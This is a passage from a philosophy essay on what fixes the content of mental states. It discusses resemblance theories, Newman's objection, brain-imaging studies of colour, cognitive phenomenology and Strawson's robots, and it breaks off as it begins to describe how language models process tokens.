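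These examples show that resemblance is not enough for representation. Ott replies that resemblance has to explain only why a representation represents one thing rather than another, not what makes it a representation at all. If only mental states are representations, a cube doesn't represent anyone's experience of it, however alike the two are.

The reply deals with the cases of the Duke and the cars, but a version of the objection about cars also applies to mental states. A visitor's experience of an elephant on Tuesday resembles her experience of it on Monday much more than it resembles any elephant. Both experiences are representations, so if each represents what it most resembles, they represent each other. To avoid this, Ott would need a separate explanation of why experiences represent things outside the mind.

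Stampe's photograph of Judy looks just as much like her twin Trudy, so likeness can't be what makes it a photograph of Judy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a photograph can be of Judy without looking much like her. Likeness is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a picture to be of a particular person. But likeness might still determine which properties a picture or an experience attributes to its object, such as red hair or a round face.

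George Berkeley's 1710 objection applies to properties too. John Locke had held that our ideas of shape and size resemble qualities in bodies, although our ideas of colour don't. Berkeley answered that "an idea can be like nothing but an idea". If we can perceive the things our ideas supposedly resemble, he argued, those things are ideas themselves. If we can't, a colour would have to be like something invisible, and hardness like something nobody can touch, which he thought made no sense.

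Someone who thinks that people perceive elephants, and not just ideas of them, can reject the first half of this argument. The second half is harder to answer, because they would have to say what a quality of an experience could have in common with an animal's surface.

### Ott's argument for phenomenal resemblance

Ott directs his argument at supporters of *phenomenal intentionality*, the view that some states have their content because of their phenomenal character. He thinks they need resemblance, whether or not they accept this. His argument has five steps.

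1. If phenomenal character fixes a state's content, the content doesn't depend on the state's history or surroundings. A brain in a vat with the same phenomenal character would have the same content.
2. An experience of a square still has to represent squareness, which is a property of things outside the mind. So some relation must connect the experience with that property.
3. The relation can't be an external one, such as causation. Nearly any state could have nearly any cause, so phenomenal character would no longer explain the content.
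4. So the relation must be internal, which means that it holds just because of what the two things are like in themselves. *Having more mass than* is roughly such a relation, whereas *weighing more than* is not, because weight depends on gravity.
5. The only internal relation that could do this is resemblance.

Supporters of phenomenal intentionality could say that the connection is basic and has no explanation, but this would leave out what they set out to explain. They could also say that a thought represents a situation by being true of it. Ott objects that this gives the wrong account of false thoughts. If someone thinks that a bare rock is mossy, the thought is false but still about that rock. We need to explain how part of the thought connects with the rock, but truth belongs only to whole thoughts.

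The last step is the weakest, because Ott supports it mainly by noting that nobody has suggested an alternative. Pitt identifies a thought's content with its phenomenal character, so no relation seems to be needed to connect the two. But this identification doesn't explain why a square tile makes the content accurate and a round one doesn't, so Ott's question still arises about accuracy.

In Ott's example, Jane looks at a black cube on a white floor. Her experience includes black, and this experienced black has a shape that resembles the cube's. Ott admits that an experience can't have a shape the way a cube does. He appeals instead to what Descartes called "objective being", roughly the way something exists by being in someone's thought, and leaves the details open.

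But the theory depends on these details. If a shape exists in Jane's experience only in the sense that the experience presents that shape, then saying that the experience resembles the cube just repeats that it represents the cube correctly. Pitt seemed to avoid this circularity by talking of resemblance when discussing the Matching View. If the experience has a shape in a more literal sense, something cube-shaped must exist in Jane's mind, perhaps in a mental space of its own. Ott needs a third possibility but doesn't describe one.

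Ott does have an answer to a related worry about perspective. As a hawk flies towards Jane, it fills more and more of her visual field, although it isn't growing, so the sizes in her experience may seem unlike the sizes of things. He replies that there are two ways to experience the scene. Someone drawing the hawk may notice how much of the view it fills, but people usually experience a bird of constant size, and that size resembles the hawk's.

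Error is a problem for any theory on which states represent what they resemble, because a state that is unlike a thing shouldn't represent it at all. Ott says that an experience can resemble a thing in some respects and not in others. If Jane has her hand on a boulder and feels the wrong shape, she may still be right about its distance and its contact with her hand. Ott thinks that if she experiences a pink elephant instead, she isn't misrepresenting the boulder, so he agrees with Montague that an experience must get enough about a thing right to represent it.

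But distance and contact are relations between Jane and the boulder, and Ott counts only what things are like in themselves when he says that an experience resembles them. He could treat Jane and the boulder together as one scene, which her experience resembles as a whole. He says that whole scenes match an experience much less often than single shapes do, especially over several minutes. Still, two scenes could be exactly alike, and he accepts that phenomenal character alone would not then determine which one the experience is of.

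### The same pattern in different things

Structural resemblance avoids the question of how a mind or brain could be grey or cube-shaped. Take a set of internal states with a relation R among them, and a set of things in the world with a relation S among them. The states structurally resemble the things if there is a mapping f, pairing each state with a different thing, such that for any two states a and b,

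**a bears R to b if and only if f(a) bears S to f(b).**

A street map works this way. The dots for two stations needn't look like stations, but one dot is above the other exactly when its station is north of the other's. O'Brien calls this *second-order resemblance*, but he defines it more loosely. Only some of the states and relations have to match, and only in the direction from the states to the things.

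Suppose a small brain region can be in three states, which differ in how fast its cells fire. The table pairs each state with a room and with a child.

| State | Firing rate (spikes per second) | Room | Child |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | Cellar, 10°C | Ann, 100 cm |
| b | 20 | Bedroom, 15°C | Ben, 110 cm |
| c | 40 | Kitchen, 25°C | Cal, 130 cm |

Let R be *fires more slowly than*. It holds between a and b, a and c, and b and c, but never the other way round. *Is colder than* holds between the matching rooms in the same way, and so does *is shorter than* between the matching children. So the states structurally resemble both the rooms' temperatures and the children's heights, and structure alone doesn't determine which the states represent.

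We could also reverse the pairing, so that a goes with the kitchen and c with the cellar, and let S be *is warmer than*. The order would still match, but the slowest firing would now stand for the hottest room.

Requiring the gaps to match as well as the order excludes some of these candidates. In the firing rates, the gap between b and c is twice the gap between a and b. The reversed pairing fails because the gap between the kitchen and the bedroom is twice the gap between the bedroom and the cellar. But temperatures and heights in their original pairings both still pass, though the heights would fail if Cal were only 115 cm tall. Matching more detailed structure therefore excludes an unwanted candidate only when that candidate happens to have a different structure.

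### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a serious, more general version of this problem in response to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that perception tells us only about the structure of the physical world. Newman showed that any set of things has any structure you like, provided it has enough members.

Suppose S holds between a teapot and the moon, the teapot and a left shoe, and the moon and the shoe, and between nothing else. If we pair a, b and c with the teapot, the moon and the shoe, in that order, the mapping satisfies the definition. We could do the same with any other three objects. So if any relation can count as S, the claim that the three brain states structurally resemble some set of things means only that the set has at least three members.

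A similar result threatens attempts to define resemblance by shared properties. Ott discusses Satosi Watanabe's "Ugly Duckling Theorem", according to which the ugly duckling is as similar to a cygnet as two cygnets are to each other. Suppose the only birds are the duckling and two cygnets, and belonging to any group of them counts as a property. The duckling and the first cygnet share two properties, belonging to the group of just those two and belonging to the group of all three. The two cygnets also share exactly two, for the same reason.

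Ott replies that not every description picks out a real property, and that people attend to some shared features, such as shape, more than others. The first point also helps against Newman's objection, because *is colder than* is a real relation, whereas the relation among the teapot, the moon and the shoe is just a list. But *is shorter than* is also a real relation, so the reply rules out the teapot but leaves both temperatures and heights as candidates.

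A set of mental states may structurally resemble several things, and O'Brien appeals to use to pick out the one it represents. He holds that a state represents something only if it changes how the system is disposed to behave towards that thing. If state c makes a person take off a jumper and state a makes them put one on, the states concern temperature, not the heights of children. Once behaviour has settled the subject matter, structural resemblance determines which temperature each state stands for.

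This is a good answer to Newman, but it relies on causation, since use consists of the state's effects. It also doesn't solve the Stopping Problem. O'Brien's main example is a thermostat with a strip of two metals that bends as the temperature changes and switches on a furnace when the room gets cold. He says the thermostat's behaviour ties the strip to the temperature of the air. But the strip's shape follows the temperature of its own metal at least as closely, and the furnace warms both. We could say the thermostat's function is to warm the room and not the strip, but this is a different kind of theory, the kind Millikan and Neander defend.

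Structure also doesn't account for error in this case. Suppose the strip wears out, so that it now takes the shape at 20°C that it used to take at 18°C. Hotter air still bends it further, so the shapes are still in the right order. The thermostat is wrong if that shape still stands for 18°C, but right if it has come to stand for 20°C. Both mappings preserve the structure, so something else, such as how the manufacturer calibrated the strip, has to determine which temperature the shape stands for.

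### How content could affect behaviour

O'Brien's main reason for favouring resemblance concerns behaviour. Three claims that many philosophers accept seem to conflict:

- People's thoughts affect what they do because of what the thoughts are about.
- What the thoughts are about doesn't depend only on the brain's own properties.
- Only the brain's own properties determine how it moves the muscles.

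The conflict is especially clear in causal theories. If a belief is about the milk in the fridge because of how milk has affected the believer in the past, it is hard to see how that history could help move her legs now.

O'Brien thinks resemblance does better, and argues for this by comparing two imaginary changes to the thermostat. In the first, the strip's shape still changes with the air temperature, but the air no longer causes the changes. The thermostat would still run the furnace properly. In the second, the air still heats the strip, but the strip no longer bends, and the thermostat fails. O'Brien concludes that the match between shape and temperature explains the thermostat's success, and that causation matters only because it normally maintains the match.

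He finds a natural example in the bacteria whose magnets steer them away from oxygen. The direction of the magnets corresponds to the direction of safe water, and this is enough to keep the bacteria alive even though, as Millikan pointed out, neither magnetic north nor the low oxygen in the water there causes the other.

The comparison is not quite fair to causal theories. Dretske's theory is about the strip's shape, and if the strip can't bend, temperature no longer affects its shape. The causal relation that matters to Dretske is therefore missing too when the thermostat fails. O'Brien also concedes that Dretske sometimes counts any non-coincidental connection as indication, which would bring his theory close to a resemblance theory.

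At any moment, the strip closes the circuit because of its shape, and it would do so whatever the temperature of the room. The strip's match with the room explains why the furnace comes on *when the room is cold*, and so why the thermostat is useful. But this match is a relation to something outside the thermostat, just as a causal history is. O'Brien accepts that any theory of content has to appeal to such relations.

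Resemblance seems to have an advantage when a system needs many graded responses. A set of states ordered in the same way as the temperatures could control a furnace that burns a little harder for each degree of cold. A smoke alarm needs only two states, on and off, so their structure explains very little. O'Brien doesn't claim to have shown that his account extends from thermostats to human thought.

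### The arrangement of colours in the brain

Whether brain states structurally resemble anything interesting is partly an empirical question. Brouwer and Heeger (2009), in *Decoding and Reconstructing Color from Responses in Human Visual Cortex*, studied it with functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. Five people looked at patterns in eight colours of equal lightness while doing a simple letter task. The colours were evenly spaced around a circle in CIE L\*a\*b\*, a standard colour space intended to make equal distances reflect equal differences in how colours look.

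The researchers trained a computer program on most of the recordings and then had it guess the colours from the rest. Random guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. They also plotted the patterns of activity along their two main dimensions of variation to see whether similar colours produced similar patterns.

| Visual area | Correct guesses, average for one person | Correct guesses, all five people's data combined | Did similar colours produce similar patterns? |
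|---|---|---|---|
| V1, the first visual area of the cortex | 56% | 93% | Not reliably |
| V4 | 33% | 73% | Yes, in nearly a circle |
| VO1, next to V4 | 27% | 48% | Yes, with one exception |
| MT+, which responds to motion | 20% | 32% | No |

Structural resemblance requires neighbouring colours to have neighbouring patterns. The program's success in V1 is not evidence of this, because the program could identify the colours as long as each had a distinct pattern, however the patterns were arranged. In V4, neighbouring colours did have neighbouring patterns, although the program was less accurate there.

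Another test confirmed the difference. The researchers left one colour out of the training data and used a model of colour-sensitive cells to identify it from the data for the others. In V1, accuracy fell from 81% for colours in the training data to 45% for colours left out. In V4, accuracy hardly changed, as we would expect if the pattern for orange lies between the patterns for red and yellow.

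So the arrangement in V4 matches a standard model of how colours *look*. The experiment didn't test whether it also matches the physical properties of surfaces, because the colours were lights on a screen. The researchers also didn't ask the five people to rate how similar the colours looked to them. Evidence from single cells is less clear. Bohon, Hermann and colleagues (2016), introducing their monkey study *Representation of Perceptual Color Space in Macaque Posterior Inferior Temporal Cortex*, still described the correspondence between this region and perceived colour as unclear.

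In *Experiences Are Representations*, Pautz compares how purple grapes, a blue ball and a green leaf look with how much light of each wavelength they reflect. The ball looks more like the grapes than like the leaf, but its reflected light is no closer to that of the grapes and may be closer to that of the leaf. Similarly, the chemicals R-limonene and citral both smell of citrus, but R-limonene's structure is more like that of R-carvone, which smells minty. Activity in a brain area that processes smells corresponds to similarities in smell rather than in chemical structure.

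Pautz uses this mismatch against *naive realism*, the view that the character of an experience comes from the colours and smells of the objects themselves. For colour, he relies on a passage from *Categorical Clustering of the Neural Representation of Color* (Brouwer and Heeger, 2013). The passage's statement about similar colours and similar brain activity is more general than Pautz's quotation of it, which adds the words "experienced" and "in area V4". The 2009 results support his reading fairly well, though only for the colours of lights.

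The 2013 experiment gives a further reason to think that the arrangement depends on the perceiver, because the arrangement in the brain changed with people's task even though the colours on the screen were the same. People saw twelve colours while either naming them or attending to something else. In V4 and VO1, colours that people put in the same category produced more similar patterns of activity, but only during the naming task. According to *Colour categories are reflected in sensory stages of colour perception*, several other imaging studies also found no effect of categories when people just looked at the colours.

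This is awkward for the theory that brain states represent whatever they structurally resemble. The patterns in V4 seem to resemble experiences of colour more than they resemble the surfaces of grapes and leaves. The theory then implies that the patterns represent the person's own experiences, when we wanted them to represent the fruit.

A defender might point out that anyone can calculate a light's position in the L\*a\*b\* space from its physical make-up. Some physical relation among lights therefore has the same structure as the patterns in V4. But scientists chose this relation because it fits human judgements of colour. If we may pick a relation just because it gives the right structure, we face the same problem as with Newman's teapot.

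### What likeness can settle without causes

Phenomenal resemblance works best for properties that have a characteristic look, such as shape. Spheres and cubes among mirrors can both cause an experience of something round, but the experience resembles roundness, not the property of being a cube among mirrors. If we can make sense of this resemblance, we can use it to solve the Disjunction Problem for such properties without appealing to causes. It doesn't solve the problem for the concept HORSE, because a cow on a dark night can look just like a horse.

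Resemblance helps less with the Stopping Problem. As in the elephant example, a visual experience can resemble a plate more closely in size and distance than it resembles the plate's image on the retina. But, as in Grice's pillar example, it resembles the plate no more closely than it resembles an identical one hidden behind a mirror, so causes still have to determine which plate the person sees.

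Structural resemblance can exclude some wrong answers to the Disjunction Problem if something else has already settled the subject matter. Suppose that a person's brain states for HORSE and DONKEY are more alike than those for COW and DONKEY, and that this reflects the animals' similarity in build. Then HORSE can't mean *cow* while COW means *horse*, because cows are less like donkeys than horses are. This stays true even if a cow sometimes causes HORSE in the dark. But resemblance may not exclude *horse or cow on a dark night*, since most of the animals it covers are horses, which are built like donkeys.

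Structure doesn't generally solve the Stopping Problem either. Animals with similar outlines produce similar patterns on the retina, so an order that holds among the animals may also hold among the patterns. The visual system can change the order, as the difference between V1 and V4 shows, and structure may then exclude an intermediate stage such as V1. But for colour, structure also seems to exclude the surfaces people are looking at.

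## Whether conscious experience fixes what a thought is about

A cow on a dark night can look just like a horse, so how things look can't settle which of the two a thought is about. Looks help even less with thoughts that involve no image. Some philosophers therefore appeal to non-sensory experience. They propose that a thought is about what the thinker takes it to be about, and that taking it this way is part of what it is like to have the thought.

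The proposal that conscious experience fixes what a thought is about applies the idea of phenomenal intentionality to thinking. If it is right, thinking has a phenomenal character of its own, apart from images, inner speech and feelings. Philosophers call this *cognitive phenomenology*.

### Which cause the thinker has in mind

Strawson holds that when Lucy thinks about Mandy the moose, her experience includes a conception of which particular thing she is thinking about, and that this conception picks out one of the thought's many causes. His solution has three steps.

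1. Lucy's causal history supplies the candidates, which are Mandy, the light, the activity in her optic nerve, and so on.
2. Lucy takes her thought to be about a certain moose.
3. Mandy is the only candidate that is that moose, so the thought is about Mandy.

Louis takes his thought to be about a moose too, but no moose is among its causes, so the third step picks out nothing.

A person can take a thought to be about Mandy without having a second thought about the first. Someone looking at a glass on a table can take her experience to be of a glass without telling herself so. Strawson thinks that this kind of taking is part of nearly all experience and is easiest to notice when it lapses. A person who stares blankly at a scene may for a moment see only an array of colours, before she sees buildings and leaves. On his view, her experience wasn't about anything while she saw only colours.

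The only alternative he considers is that the thinker's dispositions to behave, perhaps together with other facts that exclude experience, settle what the thought is about. He rejects this, using the example of a robot, because behaviour that fits the glass fits the signals coming from it equally well.

Strawson also argues that only taking makes error possible. Suppose a woman grows up in the ordinary world, and scientists then secretly connect her to a perfect simulator. She thinks there is a glass in front of her, and she is wrong. But a causal theorist can explain this error too. The woman acquired the concept GLASS from real glasses, so on a theory like Dretske's, which relies on learning, her thought still means that a glass is there. A better test would be someone who had spent her whole life in the simulator.

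### A rock in the mist

Strawson himself raises a harder case, in which Lucy looks at a rock in the mist and takes it to be a particular moose, Mandy. Her thought seems to be about the rock, since she is mistaken about the rock. But she takes her thought to be about Mandy, so the three steps give the wrong answer.

He replies that Lucy also takes the thing she is looking at to be a physical object over there in the mist. The rock fits this description, but the light and her optic nerve don't. He says the same would be true if a dark curl of mist had fooled her. If a brainstorm had caused her thought instead, the thought would still be about Mandy, not the brainstorm.

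This reply is plausible, but it needs a rule for choosing between the two descriptions. Lucy takes the object of her thought to be Mandy and to be over there in the mist, but nothing fits both descriptions. Mandy is also among the causes of the thought, because Lucy couldn't have mistaken the rock for her without having learned about her. A natural solution is to divide the thought "that is Mandy" into two parts. "That" refers to the rock and "Mandy" refers to the moose, and the thought is false because they are different things. This is close to Millar's comparison of an experience to the thought "that is square". But it gives causes a larger role, since the rock's effect on Lucy's eyes seems to be what makes "that" refer to it.

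The example of the curl of mist supports the same conclusion. The mist is hardly a physical object, and it may not be exactly where it appears to be. A description weak enough to fit it would be something like "whatever out there is causing this", which excludes Lucy's optic nerve but not the light between her and the mist.

### Rabbits, and horses or cows

John Searle uses experience to answer Quine. He calls the way a thought presents its object the thought's *aspectual shape*. For example, someone can want water without wanting H₂O, because the two desires present the same stuff differently. Searle holds that a state can have an aspectual shape only if it is conscious or could become conscious.

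Quine assumed that only facts a translator could observe can settle what a word means, and he concluded that nothing settles whether a word means *rabbit* or *rabbit stage*. Searle replies that people know in their own case that they mean *rabbit* and not *rabbit stage*, so Quine's assumption must be wrong. Pitt (2024), in *The Quality of Thought*, agrees and adds that if nobody could tell these contents apart, Quine's examples wouldn't seem to raise a problem.

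Pitt gives a similar answer to a puzzle from Saul Kripke, who asked what makes it true that a person means addition by "plus", and not some other rule that matches addition in every sum the person has done but differs in some they haven't. Pitt says the concepts of the two rules are different experiences, so the person can tell by introspection which one they are using.

Pitt has also applied this idea to the Disjunction Problem, as have Terry Horgan and George Graham. They claim that thinking of a horse is a different experience from thinking of something that is either a horse or a cow on a dark night. When the woman at the gate mistakes a cow for a horse, she has the experience of thinking of a horse, so her thought is that a horse is there, which is false. The solution also covers thoughts of horses prompted by a question about stagecoaches or by electrodes in the brain, because it doesn't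 depend on what prompted the thought.

A difference between two experiences shows at most that their contents differ, not what the contents are. A sailor can tell a red flag from a blue one without knowing what either one means. Similarly, thinking HORSE could feel different from thinking HORSE OR COW even if neither concept applied to what we think it does.

Pitt identifies a thought's content with its phenomenal character, so he can reply that experiences aren't like flags. But as with square tiles and experiences of squares, that identification doesn't explain why the phenomenal character applies to horses and not to cows.

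### Hearing with and without understanding

These solutions work only if cognitive phenomenology exists. The main argument for it compares hearing words with and without understanding them. Strawson contrasts hearing "I'm reading *War and Peace*" with hearing "barath abalori trafalon". Both are experiences of sounds, but he thinks the first also includes the experience of understanding.

In Pitt's version, Jack speaks only English and Ákos speaks only Hungarian, and both listen to someone speaking Hungarian. The same sounds reach them, but their conscious experiences are very different. Supporters of cognitive phenomenology say that understanding itself accounts for at least part of the difference.

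Critics accept that the experiences differ but attribute the difference to hearing, imagery or emotion. Ákos may hear separate words where Jack hears a stream of noise. Ákos may also picture what the speaker is describing, and he feels at ease while Jack feels bewildered.

Supporters have tried to design cases that exclude such explanations. Uriah Kriegel imagines someone who has no sensory or emotional experiences but can still reason about mathematics, and asks what this reasoning would be like. A critic can answer that it wouldn't be like anything. Elisabetta Sacchi considers a bilingual man who hears "A cat is on the mat" and then the same sentence in Italian. The sounds differ but he understands the same thing, so the two experiences have something in common other than sound.

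The experiences could still have an image in common, since the person may picture a cat on a mat both times. Pitt points out that a critic could also appeal to a general feeling of understanding, or to the absence of bewilderment. If the experiences shared only that, it wouldn't help a theory of content, because a feeling that accompanies every sentence a person understands can't distinguish thoughts of horses from thoughts of cows.

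Pitt finds the comparisons convincing but doubts they can settle the matter, because each side relies on its own introspective reports. Early psychologists reached the same impasse. Oswald Külpe claimed that people could observe themselves thinking without images. Wilhelm Wundt and Edward Titchener thought that his methods were unsound and that his subjects had actually noticed fleeting images or bodily sensations.

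Pitt prefers an argument from self-knowledge. People know directly what they are consciously thinking, much as they know that they are hungry, and he argues that this would be impossible unless different thoughts felt different. An opponent might say that some reliable mechanism in the brain gives people this knowledge without any special experience.

Many people who look for an experience of thinking fail to find it. Pitt suggests that it is faint and brief, and that inner speech usually masks it. That may be right, but it is hard to reconcile with his replies to Quine and Kripke. If the experience is so hard to detect, it would be surprising if ordinary people could use it to tell that they mean *rabbit* and not *rabbit stage*.

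### What an experience shares with its duplicates

Even if cognitive phenomenology exists, it might not give thoughts their content. Charles Siewert believes in it but denies that it determines content at all. Strawson, who also believes in it, distinguishes it from content. He imagines someone thinking that the average distance from the moon to the earth is 238,888 miles. That person's counterpart on a distant planet just like Earth, a brain in a vat, and a duplicate that had just come into being by chance could all have exactly the same experience.

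Strawson says that what these four share isn't in itself true or false. If the distant planet's moon were slightly further away, the counterpart's thought would be false while the thought on Earth was true, even though the two thinkers' experiences were exactly alike.

So causes are still needed to determine which moose a thought is about. If the distant planet had a moose exactly like Mandy, and a woman exactly like Lucy were thinking of it, each woman's thought would be about the moose she had seen or read about. Their identical experiences would settle only how far back along the causal chain to look for the thought's object.

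But it is hard to see how the experience could settle even that. Lucy's conception of Mandy has to fit a moose and not the light reflected from it. If the conception does this by itself, then what Lucy shares with her duplicates can be right or wrong about things, which seems to conflict with what Strawson says about the thought of the moon. If it does this only with the help of causes, we have to ask which ones. Moose helped to give Lucy the concept MOOSE, but so did light and patterns on her retina. The Stopping Problem then arises again for the conception that was supposed to solve it.

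When an imagined critic asks how the quality of an experience can settle what a thought is about, Strawson answers, "Ah, it just can." He considers this a basic power of conscious thought, with nothing further to explain. He adds that if God could look into a person's mind and knew what had caused the thought, God would know what it was about. That may be true, but a causal theorist could say the same of a God who looked at the person's brain and its history. The remark leaves unexplained what connects the experience with the moose, which is why Ott insists on resemblance.

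### The film in the head

Sensory experience may seem a clearer case of something that is about the world by its nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) describes an argument of this kind by Terry Horgan and John Tienson. In their example, a person sees a red pen on a table with a chair behind it. The red appears as a property of the pen, and the pen appears at a certain place in a room. Horgan and Tienson hold that all this is part of what the experience is like, so the experience could not occur without presenting such a scene.

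Papineau (2023), in *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz, and Byrne*, denies that experience represents anything by its nature, calling it "representationally dumb" in itself. He accepts that experience contains elements that persist over time and have stable features, as objects do. But he thinks an experience represents a yellow ball only because of how such experiences happen to be connected with yellow balls in the person's surroundings. It could have represented something else, just as a written word could have had a different meaning.

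Mendelovici (2023) agrees with much of this in *Truth and Content in Sensory Experience*, the essay he is answering. She compares sensory experience to a film playing in the head, and accepts that the film contains nothing from the outside world. But she distinguishes two senses of representation used by philosophers. In the first, what is represented is what appears to a person, such as a fluffy brown and white dog. In the second, it is a condition the world must meet for the state to be true. She thinks the film represents in the first sense simply by being the film it is, whether or not it does so in the second.

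She then argues that an experience is true only if the world conforms to what appears in the film. Her example is a brain in a vat that worries it is one. Its experiences correspond reliably to states of the computer that feeds it signals. If truth depended only on such correspondences, most of its experiences would be true. As Mendelovici says, this wouldn't comfort the brain, which wants to know whether the world is the way it appears.

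Papineau shares the intuition that the brain is mistaken, but he doesn't see what it would mean for the world to conform to an experience. He presumes Mendelovici wouldn't appeal to resemblance, because she sharply separates the world of appearances from the world beyond. She might say instead that an experience of a yellow ball is true if something outside has the power to cause such experiences. But the computer has that power, so the brain's experience would be true after all.

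Mendelovici admits that the film can't specify how the world has to correspond to it, since anything added to the film would be "just more movie". She hopes people can refer directly to their own experiences and the similarities among them, and then specify conditions for the outside world in those terms. She doesn't claim to have shown that this is possible.

So neither of them explains how an experience alone could set a condition for the world to meet, which favours Papineau. The brain in the vat is still a problem for him, though. He says that existing naturalistic theories can accommodate the intuition in various ways, and if the brain once had a body, its states could have acquired their content then. But if it has always been in the vat, his approach seems to imply, implausibly, either that most of its experiences are true or that they have no truth conditions.

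### Beliefs that nobody is thinking about

The woman who walks past the field believes that horses eat grass even while she is asleep. If content depends on what it is like to have a conscious thought, we need to explain how her belief has any content at that time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a strong view, on which all content is phenomenal intentionality, from a moderate view, on which any other content depends at least partly on it. Relatively few philosophers hold the strong view, and beliefs like this one are an obvious difficulty for it. In 2005 Strawson accepted that such beliefs have no content. On his account, the sleeping woman has only a disposition to think certain thoughts, which is no more a thought than a disposition to look red is something red.

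The moderate view lets her belief borrow its content from conscious states. Pitt discusses several versions:

| Philosopher | Why the sleeping woman's belief has content | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | It could become conscious | Some deeply repressed beliefs may never be able to |
| Smithies | It disposes her to make a conscious judgement with that content | A disposition to have an experience isn't an experience |
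| Strawson, in 2010 | Conscious thinking helped to produce it | An effect of an experience needn't be an experience |
| Kriegel | An ideal interpreter would attribute that content to it | Interpreters might attribute different contents |
| Horgan and Graham, as one option | It has a place in a network of states, some of them conscious | More than one interpretation might fit the network |

Pitt thinks all these versions share a deeper fault. They combine three claims that can't all be true: that content consists in phenomenal character, that only conscious states have phenomenal character, and that some unconscious states have content. Treating a state as if it had content doesn't give it content, any more than treating a thing as if it were coloured gives it a colour.

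His own options are to allow phenomenal character without consciousness, to allow states that are conscious in themselves but not for the person who has them, or to say that unconscious states guide behaviour rationally without having content. He thinks there may be room for all three.

A defender of the moderate view can say that content need only depend on phenomenal character, not consist in it. A banknote's value is real even though it depends on how people treat the note. This seems a fair answer to Pitt. But if causes and dispositions can pass content on to states without phenomenal character, causal theorists can ask why phenomenal character is needed at all.

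### Consciousness, Dennett, or something in between

Strawson thinks that either content requires experience or Dennett is right that nothing is really about anything. He rejects Dennett's position because he is as sure that his thoughts are about particular things as he is that he exists.

Strawson supports this choice by trying to show that no other condition picks out the right states. If a state has content whenever it can misrepresent, a particle's state might qualify. The particle could enter a state that it normally enters only when interacting with another type of particle, even though none was there, and have a shorter life as a result. If the state must also have a function connected with survival, states of embryos and single cells still qualify. A further requirement could be that the state guides purposeful behaviour, but Strawson objects that the line between purposeful and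 other behaviour reflects only human interests.

He also denies that functions are necessary. We can imagine a conscious being, which he calls a Pure Observer, that can't do anything for its own benefit but watches the world and sometimes gets it wrong.

These arguments leave room for a middle position. The Pure Observer is conscious, so the example doesn't show that states without consciousness lack content. A teleosemantic theorist could also accept that some states of cells have very simple content. A distinction can be real even if it isn't sharp. Viruses make it hard to say exactly where life begins, but the difference between a living horse and a rock doesn't depend on what anyone finds it useful to say.

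A middle position must also answer Strawson's complaint that, without experience, any state with content has far too much of it. One response is to accept that content is partly indeterminate. Strawson himself claims only that experience and causes together make content determinate enough, not that they make it determinate in a "magically absolute" way. Horgan and Graham consider the view that unconscious states have no determinate content, although people can usefully treat them as if they did.

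How much indeterminacy we can accept depends on which contents a theory leaves open. We could call a thought true if it is true under every content left open, false if it is false under every one, and neither otherwise.

| Contents left open | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Rabbit*, or *undetached rabbit parts* | Someone takes a hare for a rabbit | False on both, so false |
| *Horse*, or *horse or cow on a dark night* | The woman takes a cow in the dark for a horse | False on the first and true on the second, so neither |
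| *Cow*, or *cow-shaped retinal pattern* | The woman takes a plaster model for a cow | False on the first and true on the second, so neither |

Indeterminacy between rabbits and their parts matters little because it affects only unusual thoughts, such as thoughts about how many rabbits there are. But the indeterminacy in the other two rows would mean that some of the woman's most obvious mistakes weren't mistakes. Few people will mind if there is no fact about whether a frog is wrong when it snaps at a pellet, but it is much harder to accept that there is no fact about whether the woman at the gate was wrong, because once someone shines a torch on the cow, she will say she was.

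## What the internal states of artificial systems are about

Strawson uses imaginary robots to argue that a machine without experience, unlike a person who has it, could never be wrong about anything. His reason is that if the machine's states are about any of their causes, they are about all of them.

### Robots that collect pyramids

Strawson's first robot travels round a room full of coloured shapes, picks up only the purple pyramids, and drops them in a box, which tops up its energy supply. He stipulates that it has no experiences, then adds four other robots that come to do the same job but have different origins.

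| Robot | Where the hardware came from | Where the program came from |
|---|---|---|
| R1, "Luke" | People built it | People programmed it to collect pyramids |
| R2 | People built it | A freak burst of radiation gave it Luke's program |
| R3 | People built it | People programmed it to learn the task |
| R4, "Fluke" | A cosmic accident | The same accident gave it Luke's program |
| R5 | A cosmic accident | The same accident gave it R3's program |

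Luke's states might get their aboutness from the people who programmed it. In *Consciousness & intentionality (and terminology)*, an unfinished draft, Strawson gives the example of a typed description of Mount Fuji. The page is about the mountain only because the writer was thinking of the mountain, and an identical page produced by chance would not be about it. Philosophers call this kind of aboutness *derived*. Fluke's states can't have it, because nobody made Fluke. But Fluke collects pyramids just as well as Luke does, so its states might seem to be about pyramids in their own right.

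Strawson replies that the internal states would then be about far too many things. Whenever the robot Fluke deals with a purple pyramid, it is in an internal state that he calls a P-state. The P-state depends on the pyramid, but also on the signals that reach the robot's controller and on whatever happened 50 milliseconds before those signals. Strawson thinks the robot's behaviour gives no reason to choose one of these over the others as what the P-state is about.

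Strawson supports this with the example of a robot that engineers train in an electronic simulator. It acquires P-states, along with states for red spheres, which it has to avoid, and blue cubes, which it has to ignore. The engineers then move it to a real room with a matching layout. Its P-states weren't about real pyramids before the move, and its controller receives the same kinds of signal afterwards, so Strawson sees no way for the move to make the P-states about pyramids rather than signals.

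A causal theorist can say that after the move the P-states mean pyramids, because pyramids now cause them. But the simple causal rule also makes the P-states mean signals, so this reply doesn't solve the Stopping Problem.

A teleological theorist has a better answer, because signals don't replenish the robot's energy. If someone fed the same signals to the controller in an empty room, the robot would close its gripper on nothing and eventually run out of energy. Pyramids explain why the behaviour succeeds, much as food explains why snapping benefits Millikan's frog. But this answer requires a suitable history, and the simulator contained no pyramids. On Shea's account, the P-states could come to be about pyramids once collecting real ones had kept the robot running for a while.

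In the draft, Strawson doesn't mind which robots people credit with aboutness, as long as nobody confuses it with the aboutness of conscious thoughts. Some people might accept only R1 and R3, which have human programmers, and others might add R5, which learns. In the 2005 paper he argues that neither evolution nor learning marks a deep difference, and that people single out purposive behaviour because it interests them. But pyramids keep the robot running, and signals alone would not, regardless of anyone's interests. So the teleological theorist can at least explain why pyramids matter more than signals in this case.

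### From horses to a language model

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Software divides the text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers called a vector. Many layers of the network then adjust each vector based on the tokens around it. The resulting temporary numbers are the model's *activations*, while its *weights* are the lasting settings produced by training.

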